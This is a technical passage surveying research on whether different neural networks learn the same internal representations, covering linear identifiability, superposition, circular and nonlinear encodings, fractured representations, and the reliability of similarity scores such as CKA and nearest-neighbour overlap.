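where f(x) is the last layer's activations, g(y) is a vector of weights for the output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 typically have this form. Roeder and colleagues prove that if two such models assign the same probabilities, then their last layers are related by an invertible matrix, so that f′(x) = A f(x) for every input.

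The proof starts from the ratio of the probabilities of any two outputs, y1 and y2. The logarithm of this ratio is f(x) · (g(y1) − g(y2)), because the sum in the denominator cancels. The two models agree on every such ratio, so if the last layer has M dimensions, M pairs of outputs give M linear equations that connect f′(x) to f(x). Solving them gives A. The solution is unique only if the M difference vectors are linearly independent in each model. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and it requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has more than enough outputs, since it chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens and has at most a few thousand dimensions.

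This is a stronger guarantee than that one agent's latent is some function of another's. If temperature is a weighted sum of the activations in one network's last layer, the same is true of any network with the same outputs and the same number of dimensions. For two layers with 512 dimensions, 512 suitable inputs would determine the matrix between them. Neither network could have shuffled the temperature values unless the other had too. But the theorem only relates the two networks to each other, so it does not identify the direction for temperature in either of them. It also does not cover the earlier layers, where much interpretability work takes place.

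### Nearly equal predictions

Two networks trained separately never have exactly the same outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed that the result does not hold even roughly when the outputs are nearly equal as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of closeness.

Nielsen and colleagues construct two models that are both very confident. Given a picture of a truck, both put nearly all the probability on "truck", but the first model's activations for trucks lie next to those for ships, and the second's lie next to those for horses. Their outputs differ only in how they divide the tiny remaining probability, to which KL divergence gives almost no weight. As the researchers lengthened the output vectors, which made the models more confident, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001.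 The similarity between the two models' activations never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that a linear map relates them perfectly.

Something similar happened in training. Two image classifiers that differed only in their random seed had almost the same loss on test images, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the two classifiers' outputs were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1. The classifiers also had only two dimensions in which to arrange ten classes. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may be milder in large models.

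The result depends on how we measure the closeness of two models' outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared models by their logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. This comparison gives unlikely outputs as much weight as likely ones. If two models' logits are close enough, their last layers must be nearly linearly related. A small KL divergence also limits the difference in logits when no output has a probability below some minimum, but the limit is too loose to be useful, because with 50,000 possible tokens the formula multiplies the divergence by at least 23 million.

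In the same paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher network to recognize types of birds and to hold attributes such as crest colour in a linearly readable form. They then trained student networks to copy the teacher's outputs. Students that minimized KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes on their activations recovered the attributes only slightly more often than chance (1 in 33). These students may hold the attributes in a form that a linear probe can't read, but their near-identical behaviour on the task didn't make the attributes linearly readable. When students copied the logits instead, the probes did much better, though even the best result was 17 percentage points below the teacher's.

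### The linear representation hypothesis

Much interpretability research assumes that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Yao and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this is incomplete until we name the transformations under which it should hold. They find several different claims under the one name:

- Adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the concept, as when the same offset relates many pairs of words.
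- A weighted sum of the activations recovers the concept's value.
- The activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature.
- The concept occupies a subspace that may have more than one dimension. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, which takes two.

Steering vectors and readout weights transform differently under a change of basis, although both are lists of numbers as long as the activation vector and researchers often treat them as interchangeable. In the two-activation example, suppose the steering vector and the readout weights for a concept are both (1, 2). If we double the first coordinate, the steering vector becomes (2, 2), but the readout weights become (0.5, 2). The two now point 31 degrees apart, although steering and readout work exactly as before. Whether a concept's steering direction matches its readout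 direction therefore depends on how we choose to measure angles.

Yao and colleagues hold that a complete claim specifies the kind of object (a vector, a set of readout weights or a subspace), the procedure that finds it, the property it supposedly has, and the changes of basis that do not affect that property. These changes must include at least the ones the architecture already allows at that point in the network, since a property that varies among networks with the same function depends on the particular weights rather than the function. A claim about angles can meet this requirement in the residual stream, where the allowed changes are rotations, but fail to meet it for the keys of an attention head.

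They consider the objection that training returns one specific set of weights, so its angles and lengths are facts about the network we have. They accept this, but reply that anyone who wants to make a more general claim must first show that the angles stay the same across training runs. The objection is stronger for readout than for convergence. A person who monitors one deployed model needs a direction that works in that model, even if an equivalent model would need a different one. The claim that different learners share a concept is about several networks, so it can't depend on a basis that only one of them uses.

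Another response is to supply the missing geometry by choosing a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary separately are perpendicular. Yao and colleagues cite Park and others, who take this approach. They also cite Golechha and others, who reply that nearly perpendicular directions are common in any space with many dimensions, and that a standard way of rescaling the data can produce them. A right angle between two concepts may then reveal little about what the network learned.

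### What can single out a basis

A basis is privileged if something about the network or its data sets it apart from the alternatives. Nonlinear functions that act on each coordinate separately privilege a basis. If we rotate (3, 1) to (−1, 3) before a layer of ReLUs, the ReLUs replace the −1 with zero, and the rotated weights (−2, 1) then give an output of 3 instead of 5. Within such a layer, reordering and positive rescaling are in general the only linear changes that preserve the function, so individual units are a reasonable place to start looking for concepts. The residual stream has no such nonlinear function acting on its coordinates.

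A network's features need not align with its privileged basis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that features can have perpendicular directions and still be rotated relative to the neurons, in which case each neuron responds to several features. When features outnumber dimensions, no basis can give each feature its own neuron.

Sparsity can also single out a basis. Suppose two features are never active together, so the activations are either (5, 0) or (0, 5). After a 45-degree rotation they are about (3.5, 3.5) and (−3.5, 3.5). Every input then uses both coordinates, and the sum of their absolute values rises from 5 to about 7.1. A search for the rotation with the smallest sum would find the original axes. According to Yao and colleagues, with a penalty on this sum, latents can only be reordered or have their signs flipped, not mixed more generally.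 That helps only if the network's concepts are sparse. The penalty will favour some basis even when they aren't, and whether training finds the same one each time has to be tested by experiment.

Interventions on the world can separate factors that observation leaves mixed. If temperature and humidity are independent and follow the same bell curve, observation alone can't rule out their sum and difference as the true latents. Heating the air without changing its humidity changes temperature alone, but it changes both the sum and the difference. This settles the question only if the experimenter knows that the heater affects just one factor. Interventions on activations do less to fix a basis. Turning up GraphCast's cyclone feature strengthened the predicted storm, but the same change in a rotated copy of the network would strengthen it equally, because a direction's effect doesn't depend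 on the coordinates used to describe it.

Observing several environments can take the place of an experiment. Suppose that temperature and humidity both have a variance of 1 in winter, but in summer the variance of temperature rises to 4 while the two stay independent. Their rescaled sum and difference, which were independent in winter, now have a covariance of (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5, so requiring independence in both seasons rules them out. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) lists an environment index, a time stamp and a class label among the extra variables that can make nonlinear ICA identifiable in this way. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* states that the order of the sources and an invertible transformation of each one separately remain undetermined. A learner could therefore still represent temperature on a distorted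 scale, but could not mix it with humidity.

### Which statements survive

Some statements about a network remain true under larger changes of basis than others. The table assumes that later weights compensate for each change, so the network's output stays the same.

| Statement | Reordering units | Rotation | Any invertible linear map | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activations determine the temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
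| Some weighted sum of the activations gives the temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The activations fill a subspace of 20 dimensions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The directions for temperature and humidity are perpendicular | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A single unit carries the temperature | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unit 17 carries the temperature | No | No | No | No |

The natural latents theorem supports only the first row, so it doesn't distinguish a plain encoding from a shuffled one. Roeder and colleagues' theorem makes the second and third rows comparable between networks, but only at the last layer and only when the outputs match exactly. Many scores that researchers use to compare networks depend on angles or distances, so they belong with the fourth row.

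Even the second row applies only to whether a suitable weighted sum exists. Someone training a probe on a limited number of labelled examples usually adds a penalty on large weights, and Yao and colleagues point out that this penalty depends on the basis. Stretching a coordinate lets the probe use it with a smaller weight, and therefore a smaller penalty. The same examples could then produce a good probe in one network and a poor one in another that computes the same function.

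## Superposition and other distributed encodings

A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 perpendicular directions. If a network represents more variables than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a reader who measures along one of them also picks up part of what lies along the others. Researchers call this superposition. The usual model is

y = A z

where z lists the values of n features, y lists the m activations, and m is smaller than n. Each column of the matrix A is the direction of one feature, so the activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The overlap need not do much harm, because most features are absent from most inputs. At any moment, nearly every point on the globe is free of tropical cyclones.

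Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn this kind of encoding. Their network squeezes a list of features into a smaller number of activations and then tries to rebuild the list:

z′ = ReLU(Aᵀ A z + b)

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that each feature is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, and that errors on important features are penalized more. In the trained networks, some features had their own dimension, others shared dimensions and the rest were not represented. More features shared dimensions when the features were sparser. The features that shared dimensions were often arranged in regular shapes, such as pairs pointing in opposite directions, triangles and pentagons.

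An example from Shi and colleagues shows how sharing an activation between features can reduce errors. Suppose one activation has to encode two independent yes-or-no features, each present on 5 percent of inputs. If it encodes only the first, the network misses the second on 5 percent of inputs, an average of 0.05 errors per input. If it encodes the first minus the second, then 1 means only the first is present and −1 means only the second is. This code fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens on 0.25 percent of inputs. The network then gets both features wrong, so it makes an average of 0.005 errors per input.

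Reading this code well requires a nonlinear decoder. Two ReLUs are enough, one for positive values and one for negative. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network represents.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved bounds on how much superposition can help in a version of the toy model that uses an odd power, such as the cube, instead of the ReLU. They measured how far a network with d activations can reduce its error below that of always outputting zero. For a given sparsity, this improvement is at most proportional to d if the directions do not overlap or the decoder is linear. With cubes and overlapping directions, it is proportional to d³ if there are more than d³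 features, each present with probability below about 1/d³. For less sparse features, their upper and lower bounds do not match.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a weather network uses two activations to represent three rare events, each with its own direction, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cyclones, (−0.5, 0.87) for dust storms and (−0.5, −0.87) for blizzards. To read a feature, we multiply each activation by the matching component of the feature's direction and add the results.

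| Events present | Activations | Reading for cyclone, dust storm, blizzard |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Cyclone and dust storm | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one event is present, its reading is 1 and the overlap makes the other two readings negative. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the correct values exactly. With two events, the same threshold identifies the right pair but gives each event half its true strength. A reader who knows that at least one event is absent and that no feature can be negative can correct this by subtracting the lowest original reading from all three and multiplying by two thirds, which gives 1, 1 and 0. When all three events are present at equal strength, their contributions cancel, and no decoder can distinguish them from calm weather.

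Overlap also means that editing one feature can change another. Suppose someone tries to remove the network's representation of cyclones by setting the activations' component along the cyclone direction to zero. On an input with only a dust storm, this edit changes the activations from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87) and lowers the reading for the dust storm from 1 to 0.75.

A different problem arises if two features always occur together. Suppose that dust storms and high winds have directions a₁ and a₂ and the same value z throughout the data. Together they contribute z(a₁ + a₂) to the activations. Infinitely many pairs of directions have the same sum, so no method that uses only these activations can separate the two. Labels don't help, because every example has the same label for both. An investigator would have to construct inputs with high winds and no dust, or study the weights. Even then,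 the investigator may find nothing to separate. Distinguishing two things that always occur together doesn't improve the network's performance in training, so it may have one feature where people have two concepts.

### Recovering the values and recovering the directions

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives conditions under which the values in z can be recovered exactly from fewer measurements than there are features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, state two. At most k of the n features may be nonzero on any input, and A must roughly preserve the distances between such sparse lists of features. A matrix of random numbers very probably satisfies the second condition once the number of dimensions is of the order of

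m ≈ k ln(n/k)

For 100,000 features with 20 active at a time, the formula gives 20 × ln(5,000), or about 170, times an unspecified constant. The decoder selects the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would have produced the observed activations.

The condition on A is needed so that different sparse lists produce different activations. Spreading the directions as widely as possible doesn't guarantee this. The three directions in the example are spread that widely, but if features could be negative, a cyclone with a dust storm would give the same activations as a blizzard with the value −1.

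The required width also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and others for a decoder that applies one fixed linear map to every input, as a set of linear probes does. The width must then grow almost with the square of k. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the required width, whereas with the sparse decoder the width roughly doubles. The result covers the worst case over all sparse inputs, and a linear map may do better on average.

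These guarantees assume that the decoder knows A. Someone inspecting a trained network has only the activations and has to learn the directions from them, which is a separate problem. If cyclones, dust storms and blizzards never coincide, the activations lie along three rays, and the directions are visible in a plot. If two of them usually coincide, in varying strengths, the activations fill the space between their rays, and the directions are much harder to make out. Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the learned directions are the right ones, because different sets of directions may reconstruct the same activations. According to Shi and colleagues, results that identify the directions assume either a particular model of how the activations arise or an investigator who can choose the network's inputs. Sparse autoencoders are used to learn the directions without any assurance that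 a real network satisfies such assumptions.

Superposition makes features harder to locate and to edit cleanly, though reading them is comparatively easy for someone who already knows their directions and can rely on the features being sparse. Liu and colleagues show that superposition can also make two networks with identical features look dissimilar on standard similarity scores.

### Superposition in trained networks

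Researchers know how many features a toy model has. For other networks, Bereska and colleagues estimate the number with a sparse autoencoder. They calculate each feature's share of the total activation and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Four features with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each, the four together count as about 1.2. The researchers then divide this count by the number of neurons to measure superposition. A value above 1 means that features have to share neurons.

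The measure correlated strongly with the ground truth in toy models (r = 0.94). In Pythia-70M, a small language model, it peaked in the early layers and then declined. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks had at most about one feature per neuron, which Bereska and colleagues attributed to inputs that were not sparse. Outside toy models, the measure depends on the autoencoder having found the network's own features, so it can't independently confirm that a language model uses superposition.

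Networks must compute with features as well as store them. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a network with 50 ReLU neurons that has to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 features. Braun and others (2025) reported that this network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and others (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the training target. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

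Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a similar network without the mixing. It handled only half the features when training minimized squared errors, but all of them when training minimized the fourth powers of the errors, which penalizes large errors more. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers transplanted one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons, the output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the small network computes in superposition, but the result depended on an unusual training objective. Changing any one neuron to edit a feature would also disturb about ten other features.

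### The days of the week

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to solve addition problems about days and months.

On an ideal circle, Monday could be at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A reader who finds only the first coordinate can recognize Monday but can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Knowing both coordinates makes the day easy to read. Editing the day requires a rotation, because adding a fixed vector can't move every day forward by one. For example, adding the vector that takes Monday to Tuesday, (−0.38, 0.78), to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives a point well outside the circle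 and about twice as far from Friday as Thursday is.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these circles. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and others showing that Llama can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute its answer. Other researchers have traced circular arrangements to statistical patterns in the training data, so the shape alone is weak evidence about how a model reasons.

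Gupta and colleagues asked whether points between the days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early or late hour moves a day towards its neighbour, as if the circle represented continuous time. Wurgaft and others had fitted a smooth curve through the seven days and found that a model's behaviour changed smoothly as they moved its activations along the curve.

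Gupta and colleagues repeated the second experiment in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," but moved the activations along the curve in layers near the start of the network. Equal steps barely changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days, as would happen if the model had seven separate states. The output changed smoothly only when they moved the activations in layers near the end, where little further computation could alter the effect.

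They also confirmed that times of day shift the activations along the circle, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance off the circle, in a direction derived from early and late times, changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, its activations mostly stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than into the gap between the days.

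This is strong evidence against reading a point between Monday and Tuesday as Monday evening. It is weaker evidence for seven discrete states, because Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies the activations a model normally produces. Days are also discrete, and continuous quantities such as colour or temperature may behave differently.

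The researchers also found that, in ordinary web text, the same day landed in widely scattered places. The typical spread was 0.65 times the circle's radius, not far short of the distance between neighbouring days. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. When the researchers put each of the seven days into the same passage and subtracted the average, the spread fell to 0.23. A reader of a single sentence doesn't have that average, so they may misread the day even with a perfect map of the circle.

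### Magnitudes, layers and positions

A network can also distinguish values by size instead of direction. For example, the single number 3.72 could store the digits 3, 7 and 2. To read the second digit, a reader has to find the first, subtract it and multiply the remainder by ten. No single multiplier can replace these steps for every number stored this way.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, a 2024 paper on small recurrent networks, reports a code of this kind. The networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, were trained to memorize a series of tokens and repeat it. They stored the token at each position at a different magnitude, in layers like those of an onion, so any direction in activation space cuts across several layers. Networks with 48 or 64 hidden units learned only this solution. Networks with 128 or more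 gave each position its own linear subspace, although their representations were also compatible with the onion mechanism. The onion code may therefore result from an extreme shortage of space, and its relevance to large models is uncertain.

The usual search for directions will miss an onion code, and reading the code's inner layers requires reading the outer ones first. To edit an item, one has to know both its current value and the scale at which the network stores it. According to the paper, causal tests on networks typically intervene only on linear representations, so a negative result doesn't rule out an onion code.

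A value may also be spread over several places. In GraphCast, for example, a storm covers many mesh points, and the network could represent the wind at each point without representing the storm's total size at any of them. To find the size, a reader would have to collect activations from the right points and add them up. In a language model, the parts might be at different tokens or in different layers.

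In an extreme case, a network could store a temperature of 17 degrees as 60 at one token and −43 at another, and choose a different split for every input. If the splits are random enough, either number alone gives almost no information about the temperature, but their sum gives it exactly. The temperature would be hard to locate, because a search of one token or one layer at a time would find nothing. Editing it would be simple for someone who knows the rule, because adding 5 to either number raises the temperature by 5 degrees. There is no obvious reason for training to produce random splits, but less extreme ones would still weaken any search of one place at a time.

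Memory creates a similar difficulty. Shi and colleagues describe recurrent networks that repeat each input after a fixed delay. The network's state must hold several past inputs at once, along with how old each one is, so the encoding of an input changes at every step until the network outputs it. A direction that can be used to read an input one step after it arrives may fail two steps later.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

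In every encoding so far, one rule, however complicated, gives a concept's value. A network might instead use different rules for different inputs. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce this kind of encoding, which they call a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if those mechanisms interfere with unrelated ones.

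Their main example is a pair of networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so its values can be drawn as a picture too.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from 15 candidates at a time, with no target in mind. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two networks produce pictures that look identical.

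In the evolved network, the neurons' pictures become left–right symmetric in the early layers and stay that way, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures show irregular patches with fine detail that has little to do with a skull, and the two sides do not match until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight produced distortions with no clear meaning. They picked the examples that showed each network at its best, and also published the complete set.

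Kumar and colleagues think the trained network is unlikely to be a rotated copy of an orderly one. They looked at it in another basis and also varied the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt this explanation. Any weighted sum of symmetric pictures is symmetric, so if some rotation made every picture in a layer symmetric, the original neurons' pictures would be symmetric too, and they aren't. A rotation could still reveal a few symmetric directions among many disorderly ones.

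*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture as a case where two representations are equivalent on the observed data but disagree under interventions. No amount of observing behaviour would reveal the difference.

Fracture makes all three of a reader's tasks harder because the encoding varies between inputs. Suppose a weather network computed temperature in one way over land and in another over the sea. A reader who found the land mechanism could easily assume it was the only one. A probe trained on land data would fail at sea, and an edit to the land mechanism would change only the land forecasts and might disturb something unrelated.

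### From a skull to a language model

One could object that a network that draws one skull is very different from a language model. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might help. A network trained on a vast number of skulls might learn to represent symmetry as a single fact, but it might also accumulate more fragments. They leave that experiment to future work.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is mixed. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have unified its methods of counting or may only have learned to handle the missing cases, and we can't tell which from its answers. That is fair, but it means that the disappearance of such errors can't count against their hypothesis.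 The errors also support it only weakly, since a single unreliable method of adding could do worse on some objects than others.

Studies of what happens inside networks are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network trained on the board game Othello, which found that the network tracks the board with many narrow rules that apply only to particular squares. They also cite work on Anthropic's Claude, which found that the model adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating that a number around 40 plus a number around 50 is around 92. Neither finding shows how much of a large model's knowledge is fractured.

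The comparison between the skulls has another weakness. Picbreeder's visitors chose among the offspring of earlier pictures, so they favoured networks in which small changes had appealing effects. Gradient descent doesn't select for this, so it isn't surprising that changing single weights gives better pictures in the evolved network. But evolution alone doesn't explain that network's order. In a 2011 study that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same kind of evolution produced larger, more bloated networks when the target was a fixed picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that pursuing a fixed target matters more than using gradient descent.

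A follow-up suggests that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder to reconstruct a network's activations, and penalize the network when the reconstruction is poor. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. Two networks, one trained with the penalty and one without, drew almost identical versions of a Picbreeder butterfly, but the penalized network's neurons followed the butterfly's structure more closely. This comparison depends on judging the neurons' pictures by eye. Lehman and Stanley worked on both this study and the original one.

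Sheppard and colleagues also trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 97. Such networks often fit their training examples early and succeed on new ones only much later. With the penalty, the median network generalized in about one twelfth as many training steps as it did with weight decay alone, which is a standard penalty on large weights. This suggests that the more regular activations help networks learn, but nobody tested whether they were easier to read.

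Some transformers develop orderly representations without any special penalty. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes an encoding that gives each independent part of the world its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. For five independent parts with three states each, a full table of probabilities has 3⁵, or 243, entries, but the factored encoding needs only two dimensions for each part, or ten in all. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to agents that influence each other, and reports that small transformers encode a separate belief about each agent and use these beliefs in their predictions.

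These results are evidence against the idea that gradient descent always produces fractured representations. However, they come from artificial data that the researchers built out of separate parts, and the parts of ordinary text are much less clear. In *Beliefs in feedback*, a linear readout explained at least 99.8 percent of the variance in the beliefs after training. It also explained at least 83 percent in the same network with random weights, so much of what it recovered was available before the network had learned anything.

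## What similarity scores between networks measure

Researchers usually test for convergence by giving two networks the same inputs, recording the activations of one layer in each, and computing a single number for how alike the two sets of activations are. They rarely search for individual features. Since the units of different networks need not correspond, the scores compare relations among the inputs, such as whether two photographs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other.

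### Two common scores

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and others introduced in 2019, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs:

1. In each network, subtract each unit's average over all the inputs from its activations.
2. For every pair of inputs i and j, take the dot product of their activation vectors. The results form a table K, with one row and one column for each input.
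3. Multiply the matching entries of the two networks' tables, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the tables.

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²)

A score of 1 means the two tables are proportional. Rotating a network's activations leaves every dot product unchanged, so it doesn't affect the CKA score. Changing their overall scale doesn't affect the score either, but stretching them along one direction can.

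Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input, the measure takes the k other inputs with the closest activations in network A and the k closest in network B, and calculates what fraction of the k neighbours the two lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs, so it depends on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

Both scores can understate how much content two networks share. Suppose two networks are given four days: cold and dry, cold and humid, warm and dry, and warm and humid. Network A represents cold and warm as −2 and 2 in one unit, and dry and humid as −1 and 1 in another. Network B also uses one unit for each variable, but with −1 and 1 for temperature and −2 and 2 for humidity. Both networks therefore represent both variables perfectly. However, each day's nearest neighbour is the other day with the same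 temperature in A, and the other day with the same humidity in B, so the overlap for k = 1 is zero. CKA is 8/17, or about 0.47.

Scores can also be high when networks share only part of their content. Suppose both networks represent temperature as −10 or 10, but only A represents humidity and only B represents wind, each as −1 or 1. If the three variables are independent, CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. The variable with the largest spread dominates the score, and a concept that is important to a reader may have a small spread.

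### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the current interest in these scores comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola. They proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in architecture, training data and type of input. To test this, they gave 1,024 pictures to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then measured the neighbour overlap with k = 10. For each pair of networks, they reported the highest score over all pairs of layers. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision networks.

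The choice of score mattered from the start. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues themselves found only "a very weak trend" when they used CKA.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis claims much more than neighbour overlap can establish, since the ideal learners Huh and colleagues describe agree on every distance between inputs. Even if networks converged this strongly, the readout problem would remain open, because matching distances would determine a network's activations only up to a rotation and a shift.

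### How much similarity arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. The first reason is that they are wider. With a limited number of inputs, two unrelated sets of activations have a positive CKA, and this chance score tends to rise with the number of units. The second is that they are deeper, which gives researchers who report the best match over all pairs of layers more chances to find a good one. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024.

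Their remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture is paired with an arbitrary caption, and to find the best score over all pairs of layers again. They repeat this many times and take as a threshold a score that at most about 5 percent of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.375.

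Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while neighbour overlap's correlation stayed near 0.85. After calibration, they also found no agreement between models on the distances between nearby inputs. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

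Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. For a single pair of layers, the average CKA over all shuffles of m inputs is

√(D_A × D_B) / (m − 1)

where D is a layer's effective number of dimensions, a measure of how evenly its activations spread over different directions. With 1,024 inputs, two layers that each have 200 effective dimensions score 0.20 by chance, but two layers with 10 score only 0.01. The threshold for the best score therefore follows the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers where the two networks match best. Suppose that a larger pair of networks has a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.40. Its calibrated score is 0.25, which is lower than the 0.375 of the smaller pair above, although its raw score is higher.

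Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is k/(m − 1) for every pair of layers. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

The effect of calibration on CKA varied among the four families of language models that Shi and colleagues tested. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with a vision model.

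| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the chance score grew at least as fast as the raw score. When the comparison used fixed layers instead, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. The paper concludes that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

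That seems right, but the results from Shi and colleagues also make the trend in neighbour overlap less certain. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activations before rescaling each activation vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues only rescaled the vectors, the trends across BLOOMZ models at the middle layer reversed for both scores, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The evidence on model size is also limited, since they tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and three of OpenLLaMA.

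### How many neighbours networks share

A trend in neighbour overlap can be strong even when the overlap is small. Shi and colleagues measured overlap on up to 16,384 captioned photographs. With k = 10 nearest neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models was 0.091 with 256 photographs and 0.0085 with all of them, so even with the smallest set, the two networks shared fewer than one neighbour in ten. Koepke and others inferred from a similar fall that networks share only coarse structure.

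But the test also becomes harder as photographs are added. The ten nearest neighbours among 256 photographs might all show dogs, while among 16,384 they might all show brown dogs on beaches. Chance overlap also falls, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose relative to chance, from about 2.3 times to about 14 times. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours, k, in proportion to the number of photographs, the overlap stayed roughly stable. The networks share much less of the fine detail than of the broad groupings.

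*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The paper's method connects all the inputs in each network by the tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. This overlap generally rose with capability even after calibration, but the trend flattened as the shared links were required to match more closely in length. However, every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 percent of the shared ones, so the tree score mostly measures neighbour overlap with k = 1.

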